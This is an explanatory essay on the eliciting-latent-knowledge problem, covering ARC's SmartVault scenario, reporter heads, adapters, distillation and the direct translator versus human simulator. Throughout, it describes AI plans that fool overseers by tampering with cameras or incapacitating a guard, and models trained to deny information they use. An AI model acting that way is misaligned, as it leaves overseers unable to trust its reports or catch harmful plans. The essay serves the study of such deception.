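# Modified models that answer questions about what a model knows while leaving its other outputs unchanged

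## Background: what a trained model computes but does not output

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem in AI safety of getting a trained machine-learning model to answer questions truthfully about things that its computation depends on but its outputs do not show. The problem exists because most of what a neural network computes never reaches its output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. They start from an original model that does some job, such as forecasting video, and ask for a modified model that takes the same inputs, does the job about as well, and can also answer questions in ordinary language. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world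 and a human's.

### From input to output

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a fixed function to each sum. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The adjustable multipliers in the sums are called weights. Each layer passes its new list to the next, and the last list is the output, which may be a label for a photograph, a predicted video frame or, in a language model, a probability for every word fragment that could come next. The lists in between are called the network's activations, or its internal or latent state. Each position in one of these lists is called a unit.

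Training sets a network's weights. For each example, the network computes an output, a loss function measures how far that output is from the desired one, and an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the loss to find a small change to every weight that would reduce it. The training data specify desired values only for the output, so the units in the middle take on whatever values help produce that output.

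A textbook chapter, *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*, has a case small enough to check by hand. The network takes three inputs, x, y and z, each 0 or 1, and should output y when x is 1 and z when x is 0. Two hidden units are enough. A person who picks the weights can make the first unit equal 1 exactly when x and y are both 1, and the second equal 1 exactly when x is 0 and z is 1. The output then comes close to 1 if either unit is on. Training the same network from random weights produced a different arrangement:

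| x, y, z | Correct output | Hand-set units | Hand-set output | Trained units | Trained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.993 | 5.21 and 3.79 | 0.999 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.007 | 5.21 and 0 | 0.000 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.993 | 0 and 0 | 0.993 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.007 | 2.74 and 0.17 | 0.002 |

The outputs nearly agree, but the hidden values have little in common. In the trained network, the first hidden unit is 5.21 in two cases with opposite correct answers, and both hidden units are zero in the third row, where the output should be 1. Another training run would produce different weights. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, compared with eleven in this network.

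Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, make the same point about image classifiers. The loss acts directly on the last layer, and any order in earlier layers is a by-product. They also distinguish having information from having it in a usable form. The raw bytes of a photograph of a lion contain all the information in the picture, but a person can recognize the danger only from the picture. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe people as specifying how models learn, "but not what they learn".

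### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain their problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators meant to keep a diamond safe from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system controls them. The core of that system is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge how good each forecast looks, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then considers many candidate sequences and executes the one whose forecast scores best. Nobody has to understand the actions, many of which are too complicated for a person to follow.

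People judge the forecast footage rather than the room itself. Suppose one sequence of actions keeps the robber out, and another lets the robber leave with the diamond but ends with a photograph of it fixed in front of the lens. Both forecasts show a diamond on a pedestal, and both score well. The search returns whatever scores best, so it can pick the second without any intention to deceive. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors, which would make such tricks harder, but they are unwilling to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system could find plans that defeat all of them together. They count even a guard who walks into the vault and writes a report as a sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

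The predictor, however, has to take account of the tampering. In a third plan, the robber takes the diamond and leaves the camera alone, so the correct forecast shows a bare pedestal. A predictor that gets both this forecast and the one for the plan with the photograph right must have computed the photograph's effect somewhere between reading the actions and producing the frames. Otherwise it would have forecast a bare pedestal both times. Christiano and colleagues write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering in this sense. The argument doesn't establish what form the knowledge takes, and it could be as unhelpful to a human reader as the two zeros in the third row of the table.

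The judging would work again if the people could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on the predictor's own information. They could reject a plan whenever the answer was "no", without finding out how the trick worked or understanding anything else about the predictor. Plans that merely fool the camera would stop scoring well, and the search could go on as before. The question concerns a physical object and has a definite answer, and it does not require anyone to decide whether an AI is "lying". ARC kept the example in a later post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, where the task is to distinguish forecasts in which the diamond "actually" stays from those in which it only appears to.

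### Giving a trained network a second job

The predictor outputs only video, so it cannot answer questions. The most direct remedy is to add a second head, a small output module that sits on top of layers it shares with other heads. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first working out what is happening and then turning the result into video. The new head, which they call the reporter, would start from the same intermediate result and produce answers. They add that a real model may not divide so neatly into these two steps.

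Training a new head on shared layers can affect the model's performance on its old task. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) describes the options for image classifiers. Freezing the shared layers and training only the new head leaves the old outputs exactly as they were, but the new head usually does worse because the shared layers may not represent everything it needs. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train existing weights on new data, normally in small steps, tends to help the new task and harm the old one, because the shared weights change while the old head does not. Keeping a separate copy of the network for each task avoids this conflict but requires running every copy.

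Adapters offer a way round this. The usual kind comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), who freeze every original weight and add a small trainable correction. Where a layer multiplied its input x by a weight matrix W₀, it now computes

h = W₀x + BAx,

in which A and B are two thin matrices and only they learn. B starts at zero, so at the outset the network behaves exactly as before. The saving is large. A square matrix 12,288 numbers wide, the width of the language model GPT-3, has about 151 million entries; A and B at rank 4, meaning that the correction passes through a bottleneck of four numbers, have 98,304 between them. For the whole of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that a new task requires from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Leaving out the product BA, or subtracting it if someone has merged it into W₀, brings back the original model.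 An adapter therefore works as a switch: on for answering questions, off for the original job. (Hu and colleagues themselves reserve the word "adapter" for an older design that inserts extra layers. Later work uses it for LoRA too.)

If the weights that do the original job must change, distillation can help keep the model's outputs the same. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed it to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one, by training the small network to match the large one's output probabilities as well as the correct labels. A classifier that sees a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still many times the probability it gives "carrot", and that ratio carries information about how the network generalizes. To give these small probabilities more influence on training, Hinton and colleagues soften the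 outputs with a setting called temperature. At temperature 2, a split of 0.99 to 0.01 becomes roughly 0.91 to 0.09. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs.

Li and Hoiem instead used the method to preserve a network's performance on an old task while training it on a new one. They recorded the original network's outputs on the images for the new task, then trained all the weights on the sum of two losses, one for errors on the new task and one for departures from the recorded outputs. A multiplier on the second loss sets how much the old behaviour counts. The second loss constrains outputs only on the training images, which may represent the old task poorly, but the method preserved old performance well in their experiments. *Training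 Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a form of distillation to keep a chat assistant's behaviour from changing while the same weights learn to answer questions about the assistant.

### Probes and how to score them

A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations at one layer of a network and learns to predict the answer to one fixed question, such as which object a photograph shows. It has its own weights, and training it does not change the network's. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the term for this use, trained one linear probe per layer and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probes trained to name the object were wrong in 99% of cases at the input and 31% after the last block of layers, with error falling almost steadily in between. The pixels already contained the information, and the layers put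 it into a form that a simple classifier could use.

Probes and other detectors usually output a score, and a common measure of how good the scores are is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *Classification*, an introductory lesson, explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for camera tampering gives three tampered forecasts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four untampered ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The tampered forecast scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a forecast, but the probe's errors do. With a threshold of 0.5, this probe would miss one tampered forecast and wrongly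 flag one untampered one; at 0.35 it would miss none and still wrongly flag that one.

### Why not simply ask a chatbot

Being able to answer questions does not ensure that a model reports what it knows, because its answers are outputs like any others, produced by the same kind of training. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) describe two ways this training can lead to false answers. A model that learns to imitate human text will reproduce common misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may give false answers whenever the raters cannot tell. They expect that making the model larger will not fix this by itself, because the problem lies in the training objective and not in the model's abilities. In the SmartVault, raters who see only the doctored footage would mark "yes, the diamond is there" as correct.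 Training on their marks can produce what ARC calls a human simulator, which answers as a person watching the footage would, instead of a direct translator, which would report what the predictor had computed.

A related problem arises when a model is asked to explain its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the explanation comes from a further run of the network, with the earlier answer in its input. This run isn't guaranteed to use whatever drove the answer, and might build a plausible story from the answer alone. If the explanation leaves out a cause that experimenters know to be at work, they can't tell from the transcript whether the second run didn't use that cause or used it without mentioning it.

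A model can use information while denying that it has it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models to do this. One of them writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a milder gap in six ordinary open-weight models. They gave Qwen2.5-72B a definition of "unilateralism" and asked for the word. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, yet picked the right word from four options in every ordering they tried. When they added that the word begins with u, it produced "unilateralism" 20 times out of 20; without the letter, or with a wrong one, it never did. When they rejected its answer and let it report that the word was on the tip of its tongue, it replied that it did not know the word. Xia and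 colleagues call this episode unusually clean, but across their English items, a correct first letter still raised success by 50 percentage points compared with a plain second try. The models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating failed from successful naming. Signals that the researchers computed from the models did separate the two, in two cases before the model had produced any output. Neither the models' reports nor the computed signals reliably indicated whether a model would recognize the word it had failed to produce.

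## The 2021 specification: what the modified model must add and what it must keep

Christiano and colleagues set out what would count as a solution in a short appendix to their report. They start from the standard parts of a machine-learning project: an architecture M_θ, meaning a network with adjustable weights θ; a loss ℒ; and an optimization algorithm that looks for weights with a low loss. Training produces the original model, which they call the unaligned benchmark because they measure the modified model against it.

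Someone who proposes a solution has to supply a modified architecture, M_θ⁺, and a way to train it. M_θ⁺ has the same inputs and outputs as M_θ, except that after producing all its other outputs it can answer a question Q in natural language. Training it must take a similar amount of computation. The proposal succeeds if the trained model meets these conditions:

- It runs in about the same time as the original model.
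- When nobody asks it a question, its loss ℒ is about the same as the original model's.
- When somebody asks Q, it does not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer A′.

Christiano and colleagues call the condition on answers the most important. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody has a way to determine what a model knows. Comparing running time and loss requires only a clock and test data.

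### What the modified model adds

The appendix extends the problem beyond video. The loss could instead measure errors in predicting how people label images, or how badly an agent does in a real environment. Christiano and colleagues expect the problem to apply almost unchanged to any system that learns by gradient descent (the gradual adjustment of weights to reduce a loss) and has acquired knowledge that helps it perform its task. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals. One reader asked whether a method had to work for arbitrary architectures, and ARC answered that it did, approximately, but that a method limited to transformers, the design behind most language models, would still be interesting.

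The same reader asked whether it would be enough to tailor a model to one question, such as where the diamond is. ARC thought that a single question might be a good place to start research, but it wanted a strategy that would also work for other questions. In the SmartVault, for example, a probe that detects a covered lens would not detect a fake diamond. People can't list every trick in advance, so they need to be able to ask about whatever looks odd in a particular forecast. Christiano and colleagues thought one reliable answer would still have some value, because developers could train a general reporter to agree with it.

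Because the answer comes last, the model completes its forecast before it processes Q. Neither the question nor the answer can therefore alter the forecast within a single run. Language models need an extra precaution. They read the conversation so far before writing each reply, so an answer left in it would become part of the next input. To prevent this, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* keeps questions and answers out of the text that the assistant reads.

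However, the order of the outputs does not protect the forecasts during training. If the reporter shares weights with the predictor, learning to answer questions can change the forecasts on every later input, and only the condition on loss limits that change.

### Three strengths of "unchanged"

The strictest meaning of "unchanged" is that the modified model gives exactly the same output as the original for every input. Freezing the original weights or switching off an adapter achieves this. A looser meaning is that the two models give nearly the same probabilities, which is the aim of distillation. The loosest is that they have a similar loss, which is all ARC requires.

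A coin toss shows how much room that leaves. Suppose the original model gives heads a probability of 0.6, the modified model gives it 0.4, and the coin is in fact fair. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to whatever happened; with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Heads and tails each come up half the time, so the original model's expected loss is

−½ ln 0.6 − ½ ln 0.4 ≈ 0.714 nats.

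For the modified model the two terms change places and the total stays the same. Judged by loss, nothing has happened. The usual measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if they are identical. Here it is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081 nats.

The correct forecast, 0.5, would have an expected loss of 0.693 nats, about 0.020 less than either model's. So the two models are about four times as far from each other, in nats, as either is from the truth. A program that bets on heads whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5, and on tails otherwise, would bet on heads with the original model and on tails with the modified one.

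Loss is also an average over many inputs. If the modified model's loss is 0.01 nats lower on 99% of inputs and 0.99 nats higher on the remaining 1%, the average stays the same. This could be serious for the SmartVault, because its search for plans will tend to find any bad forecasts that make poor plans look excellent, however little those forecasts add to the average loss.

Requiring close probabilities can also miss large changes on rare events. Suppose the original model gives a break-in a probability of one in a thousand and the modified model gives it one in a million. The KL divergence between them is only 0.006 nats, but when a break-in happens, the modified model's loss is 6.9 nats higher. A developer who cares about rare events has to test on them directly or require identical outputs.

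In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, distillation preserves the assistant's capabilities, but the distribution of its responses still shifts measurably. This result would probably satisfy a requirement of similar loss, but it does not satisfy a requirement of identical outputs.

ARC's looser standard allows more kinds of solution. Christiano and colleagues mention two ways to train M_θ⁺: fine-tune the trained original model to answer questions, or optimize a new loss ℒ⁺ from the start. A model trained the second way will almost never reproduce the original's outputs exactly, though it may do the job equally well. But the condition on answers concerns what the *modified* model knows, so if its forecasts differ from the original's, its answers may not explain why the original made a particular forecast. This matters a good deal to someone investigating a system already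 in use, though it hardly matters to someone who plans to replace the original model.

### Why the modification has to be cheap

The appendix gives no figure for "similar" computation. Elsewhere in the report, Christiano and colleagues ask for only slightly more computation than it takes to train the original model. Ideally, this extra computation would grow more slowly than the original model's as models get larger. During the prize contest, ARC suggested that training the reporter might take roughly 10% of the computation needed to train the predictor. A method that doubles the reporter's computation would then raise the overhead only from 10% to 20%.

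Changing the predictor's training is riskier. One suggestion was to reward the predictor for using concepts that researchers could easily find and recognize inside it. ARC objected that the most effective concepts for prediction might be incomprehensible to people. A predictor trained to avoid them could be weaker, and a developer who used it would lose out to one who didn't. ARC concluded that a competitive proposal should mostly leave the predictor's training unchanged. This is narrower than the written specification, which permits a new loss from the start.

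Christiano and colleagues set these conditions because they fear that systems which search for plans nobody understands will work very well, and that commercial pressure will lead someone to deploy them despite the risks if the safer version is slow or weak. Running time matters because the SmartVault's search needs a forecast for each candidate plan. If the predictor took ten times as long, the search could examine only a tenth as many plans in the same time. The condition on running time therefore applies whether or not someone asks a question, while the condition on loss applies only when nobody does.

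Developers could train a model to predict what people would predict, rather than what will actually happen. This model could easily meet the condition on answers, because its forecasts would contain only what people could have worked out, perhaps with AI assistance. But its forecasts would be worse than the original model's, so it would fail the condition on loss.

Limited resources are not the only obstacle. When a reader asked for a method that solves the problem but takes too many resources to use, ARC knew of none that would preserve superhuman abilities. It said that finding one would be major progress.

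### Which questions count

Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to "narrow" elicitation, where the questions already mean something to the person asking and the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. One such question is whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake and run off with the real one. A method has not clearly failed if it gets a borderline case wrong, such as whether a thief has stolen the diamond by replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years. A surprising answer to an ambiguous question doesn't count against a method either. If "Is there a diamond in the room?" could mean either what is there or what people believe is there, the answer may only show that the question was poor.

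The task is still demanding under this restriction because the model has to distinguish between different reasons for the same appearance. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no concept of a lasting object. Someone asks it, "is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" If nothing has happened to the chair, the AI should say yes, since in human terms that is why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If someone has swapped it for a matching copy, the AI must not say that the chair has simply been standing there. If someone has replaced it piece by piece, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but it would still be false to say that nothing had happened to it.

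In another of their cases, the AI knows that a virus causes flu, while the people asking the questions blame miasma, or bad air. Narrow elicitation doesn't require the AI to teach them about germs. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern that people call miasma. If a terrorist looked up the guest list and poisoned all ten, it should say that miasma was not the cause, even though the pattern looks the same. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy. They would not count a mistake about miasma as proof that a method fails, because the human theory is too poor to support unambiguous statements.

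A good answer therefore sometimes uses concepts that the model does not use itself. A model with no use for the concept of miasma should sometimes still say that miasma was present. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) avoid such cases in their formal version of the problem, which represents the world and the model's beliefs about it as causal diagrams. They assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This makes honesty much easier to define, but it leaves out the translation between concepts that the chair and miasma cases require.

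The narrow problem also excludes events that people have no way of asking about. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and tiny machines in his brain nudge him towards 7, the model may attribute the choice to chance, since people would treat it as chance anyway. But if she asks for the capital of France and a machine has taken over the part of his brain that recalls facts, the model must not answer that Bob said "Paris" because he learned it at school.

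Christiano and colleagues think that narrow answers might be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If people stay alive and well, they can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves, and if it ever becomes unclear whether they are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. But narrow answers would not expose every danger. An advertisement could change someone's values in a way the person doesn't understand, and the model could truthfully answer that nothing recognizable had happened. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with such manipulation by other means, though they describe those plans as unfinished.

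### What counts as knowing

The condition on answers requires them to match what the model knows, even if the model is wrong. If a robber fools the predictor as well as the people watching, the modified model may wrongly say that the diamond is safe and still meet the condition. Friedl and colleagues similarly call an answer honest if it gives the value that the model considers most probable.

Christiano and colleagues list signs that together make a strong case that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, but they do not define knowledge. The table applies these signs to the plan in which the robber takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. The question is "Is the camera showing the room itself?", and the reporter answers "yes".

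| Sign that the model knows better | In the SmartVault |
|---|---|
| The question has one plain meaning and concerns something in the outside world | Either the camera has a clear view of the room or it doesn't |
| The two answers are very different | "Yes" and "no" |
| The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand | A photograph in front of a lens hides what is behind it |
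| The model understands how people use the relevant words | It can predict what people would say about cameras and photographs, even in imaginary cases |
| The best output depends on the thing in question | Without the photograph, the correct forecast would be a bare pedestal |
| Something in the model's computation varies reliably with it, and this lowers the loss | Some activations differ when a plan includes the photograph, and the forecasts are more accurate as a result |
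| In this particular case, the output does much better than it would if the given answer were right | The forecast of a diamond matches the footage, but it would be badly wrong if the camera had a clear view |

The signs that concern the model's computation are meant to rule out coincidence, so the model's success has to depend on the activations that vary with the photograph. The choice of question matters because once the photograph covers the lens, the footage looks the same whether or not the robber takes the diamond. An accurate forecast is therefore good evidence that the predictor has accounted for the photograph, but much weaker evidence that it has computed the diamond's location. The answer to the question about the camera would be enough for the SmartVault's owner to reject the plan.

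Christiano and colleagues do not claim that knowledge requires all these signs, and they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary network. They also accept that a model could show all of them without convincing people that it knew. They write that until someone solves the problem, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment", which they call unsatisfying. Philosophers have not since supplied a replacement for human judgment. Friedl and colleagues note that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that people still dispute whether AI systems have beliefs at all.

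One objection is that even a reporter that reads the predictor's internal state without simulating a human could read the wrong thing. A network can represent a claim without relying on it. To forecast a robbery, the predictor may have to work out what the robber believes, what a guard would conclude and perhaps what another AI would infer from the same sensors. If one of these observers is right throughout training, a reporter that repeats that observer's opinion will give perfect answers until the observer makes a mistake. The predictor might also consist of specialized parts that disagree, so that its overall view is not represented in any one place. Other beliefs may be only implicit in how the network uses what it represents. A reporter would have to infer these, and might give plausible guesses instead.

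Christiano and colleagues say that arguments about what a model "really knows" don't yet arise, because every method proposed so far fails in some case where nobody would doubt that the model knew better. They would consider it significant progress if only the doubtful cases were left. During the prize contest, ARC added that capable models make the best test cases because there are more things they definitely know. ARC saw no latent knowledge in a linear regression, which just computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but thought the question of what a model knows arises even for a two-layer network that solves several related problems.

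The reply is a good reason to begin work without a definition, because one clear failure is enough to reject a method, and people can recognize a clear failure without settling what knowledge is. The reply is less helpful to a developer who has a method with no known failures and must decide whether to trust its answers. A reporter that has learned to repeat the opinion of an imagined observer will have the same record as one that has learned to translate what the predictor knows, as long as the observer has been right so far.

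## The first design: a second head that reads the original model's internal state (2021)

The simplest design in the report by Christiano and colleagues gives the predictor a second head, the reporter, which shares all the predictor's layers except those that produce the video. To train the reporter, people label only situations they fully understand. For example, a weak AI could run the vault so that anyone watching can follow what it does. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things that nobody can follow.

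Christiano had described this approach earlier in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. In his example, a model learns both to make money and to answer questions about the world. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should be able to tell its owner about the merger. Christiano's impression was that many machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected a strategy like this to work once models were capable enough. They argue that the model already has the information, so putting it into words may be the most natural way to get the training answers right. However, the model could also get them right by predicting what a person would answer, and a model that forecasts human behaviour may already have most of the abilities this requires.

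### The losses

Christiano and colleagues make the design concrete with a variational autoencoder, a type of model that learns to encode each example as a list of numbers, z, and to reconstruct the example from it. In the SmartVault, z stands for everything that happens in one possible future. The predictor consists of three models, whose weights together make up θ:

- The prediction model reads the earlier footage and the planned actions and gives a probability distribution over z, written p(z | before, action).
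- The posterior model also reads the later footage, so it can judge what actually happened. Its distribution is q(z | before, action, after).
- The observation model turns z into a distribution over the later footage, p(after | z).

To make a forecast, the system draws a z from the prediction model and passes it to the observation model. Training minimizes the standard loss for such models:

L_video = KL( q(z | before, action, after) ‖ p(z | before, action) ) − E[ log p(after | z) ], with z drawn from q.

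The KL term is the divergence between the model's probabilities after it processes the later footage and its probabilities before. If the footage raises an outcome's probability from 0.9 to 1, this term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats; if it raises the probability from 0.1 to 1, the term is about 2.3 nats. The other term is large when z reproduces the footage poorly.

(The pseudocode that Christiano and colleagues print draws z from the prediction model in both places. Taken literally, it would make the posterior model useless, because the easiest way to reduce the KL term would be to ignore the later footage. They describe the loss as the standard one, so this is probably a slip.)

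The reporter has its own weights, φ. It takes a question Q and a z, and returns an answer. During training, a person watches the whole episode, asks a question that seems to have a clear answer, and scores the reply. A good answer has a loss of zero:

L_answer = E[ loss_human(before, action, after, Q, reporter_φ(Q, z)) ], with z again drawn from q.

The next table shows which weights each term changes directly, if the three models have separate weights within θ.

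| Term | Prediction model | Posterior model | Observation model | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | yes | yes | no | no |
| −log p(after \| z) | no | yes | yes | no |
| L_answer, with θ frozen | no | no | no | yes |
| L_answer, trained jointly | no | yes | no | yes |

The pseudocode does not make clear whether L_answer should change θ. If L_answer does change θ, it can affect the forecasts indirectly, because it alters the posterior model and the KL term then pulls the prediction model toward the posterior model.

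The reporter is trained on z drawn from the posterior model because people can label only what they have seen. When the vault is choosing a plan, there is no later footage, so z has to come from the prediction model. The reporter answers for the one definite future that each z describes, so the owner can estimate a probability by drawing many futures and counting the answers. If the reporter answers "gone" for 30 of 100 draws, the estimated probability that the diamond is gone is 30%.

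### Two reporters with the same training loss

Christiano and colleagues test the design on an imaginary predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend only on the variables that point to it. A variable can be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as narrow as the voltage on a wire. The predictor takes the earlier footage and the actions as given, works out the joint probabilities of everything else, and outputs the probabilities for the later footage. The people who label the training data also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables.

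Real networks are not this tidy, but ARC wants a method that works however the predictor reasons, so one plausible predictor on which a proposal fails is enough to rule it out. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that a messier predictor would make an honest reporter easier to train.

Christiano had already written down the two ways of answering in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let s be a history of the world in human terms, P(s) the probability that a person gives it, O(s) what the cameras would show if it were true, and ω the footage. A person who reasons perfectly from the footage answers with

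HumanAnswer(Q, ω) = Answer(Q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The AI has its own histories s′, with probabilities P′ and predicted footage O′(s′). To answer in human terms, it needs a map c from its histories to human ones:

IntendedAnswer(Q, ω) = Answer(Q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

A reporter that computes IntendedAnswer is called a direct translator. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks which description they fit. A reporter that computes HumanAnswer is called a human simulator. It takes only the actions and footage from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

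The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers about one more plan, which reads the same memory location over and over. This corrupts the neighbouring memory and freezes the camera's picture, and the robber then takes the diamond. The predictor has learned about this effect, but people have not. Before watching the footage, a person would give the plan a 1% chance of interfering with the camera and, independently, a 50% chance of stopping the robber. The footage shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if the camera is frozen, so the probability that it shows one is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. Given this footage, the probability that the diamond is there is 0.5/0.505, or 99%. The human simulator reproduces this reasoning and answers that the diamond is safe. The direct translator uses the predictor's own variables, which represent the frozen picture and the missing diamond,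 and answers that the diamond is gone.

| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond in the vault? | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | yes | yes | yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | yes | no | no |
| The robber takes it in full view, and the weak AI then tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | yes | no | no |
| The plan freezes the picture through the memory fault, and the robber takes the diamond | no | no | yes |

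Adding more examples like the first three would not help, because the two reporters would give the same answers and have the same loss. Ordinary regularization, which favors simpler functions, should rule out a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana". It doesn't clearly rule out the human simulator, which follows one consistent rule. The next section describes penalties that might distinguish the two reporters.

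Christiano and colleagues also give an example in which the translation is clearly defined. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which simple rules about neighbours determine which cells live at the next step. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid. People have learned to recognize objects by these counts, including a still object of four cells that they call A. Suppose A is a two-by-two square. Four live cells around an empty one also stay still and give the same count. A human simulator would probably call this second pattern A, but a direct translator would compare the cells and say that it isn't. They can disagree even though no one has tampered with the observations, because the counts contain less information than the predictor's state.

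In the SmartVault, the search for plans makes such disagreements matter more. A reply in the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's announcement points out that as tasks become more demanding, a good outcome becomes harder to achieve, while corrupting the sensors stays about as hard as before. If the reporter is a human simulator, both count as success, so the search increasingly favors plans that corrupt the sensors.

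### Labelling errors

The tie between the two reporters assumes that every label is correct. But the labels are human judgments, and people make mistakes. When the model can predict a mistake, the human simulator repeats it and matches the label, while the direct translator does not. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, don't give the human simulator this advantage because it can't predict them.

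A rough calculation shows that a small number of labelling errors can make training favour the human simulator. Suppose that, apart from these errors, training favours the direct translator by 1,000 bits, equivalent to starting odds of 2^1000 to 1. Suppose also that the direct translator gives each mistaken label a probability of one in a thousand, while the human simulator gives it a probability close to one. Each mistake then reduces the direct translator's advantage by about 10 bits, so 100 mistakes eliminate it. That is one label in 10,000 if there are a million labels, but one in ten million if there are a billion. An error rate that is harmless in a small dataset can therefore make training favour the human simulator in a large one.

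Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is to have people compare the reporter's answer with an alternative and penalize it only if it is unambiguously worse, rather than train the reporter to match human answers word for word. People then don't penalize differences of wording or have to judge cases they are unsure about. This works poorly if the reporter gives probabilities, because it is hard to say that an answer of 10% was unambiguously wrong if the diamond stayed in the room. The autoencoder avoids most of this difficulty because its reporter describes one definite future at a time.

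People can still be confident and wrong, so a second AI could point out how they might be mistaken. People would then decline to judge more often, which is acceptable as long as enough clear cases remain. Christiano and colleagues think this may bring error rates as low as one in a billion. An AI that can predict both a human judgment and the truth should find the flaw in the judgment fairly easily. They admit that a sufficiently sophisticated critic could make people doubt everything, and hope that methods such as debate between AIs would prevent this.

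Developers could also look for labeling mistakes after training. If a few labels determine which of the two reporters training produces, those labels should have an unusually large influence on answers where the reporters disagree. Developers could find them with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a given output, and then recheck or discard them. Needing fewer labels would also help, since a reporter that learns from 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But the hard cases may be those where translation is complicated, and a complicated reporter could need a lot of data.

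How much these remedies matter depends on whether training has any tendency to find the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues treat labelling errors as the lesser problem, because perfect labels won't create that tendency, and if it exists, training should tolerate some errors. They contrast this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI alignment, who expected that for a powerful enough system the best explanation of the labels would always involve the person who gave them. Christiano and colleagues have the better argument about which problem to address first, because nobody can say how accurate the labels must be without knowing how many errors training can tolerate. But they had not tested their proposed remedies on a trained reporter.

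### Freezing or sharing the layers

Freezing θ keeps the forecasts unchanged but limits the reporter to the information already in z. The observation model produces the later footage from z alone, so z has to contain everything that determines the frames, though not necessarily their causes. In principle, z could be an encoded copy of the later footage, with all the reasoning about robbers and cameras done inside the prediction model, and the predictor could still reach the same video loss. A reporter that read only z would then have no more information than a person watching the screen. In one variant, Christiano and colleagues let the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, which would give it access to the earlier steps inside the prediction model.

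Joint training could instead push the missing information into z, but it might change the forecasts. It also gives training another way to produce the human simulator. A predictor that forecasts footage of guards and robbers needs a good model of how people think, and the reporter can use that model to work out how a person would answer. Christiano and colleagues think this weight-sharing is almost inevitable if the two parts train together.

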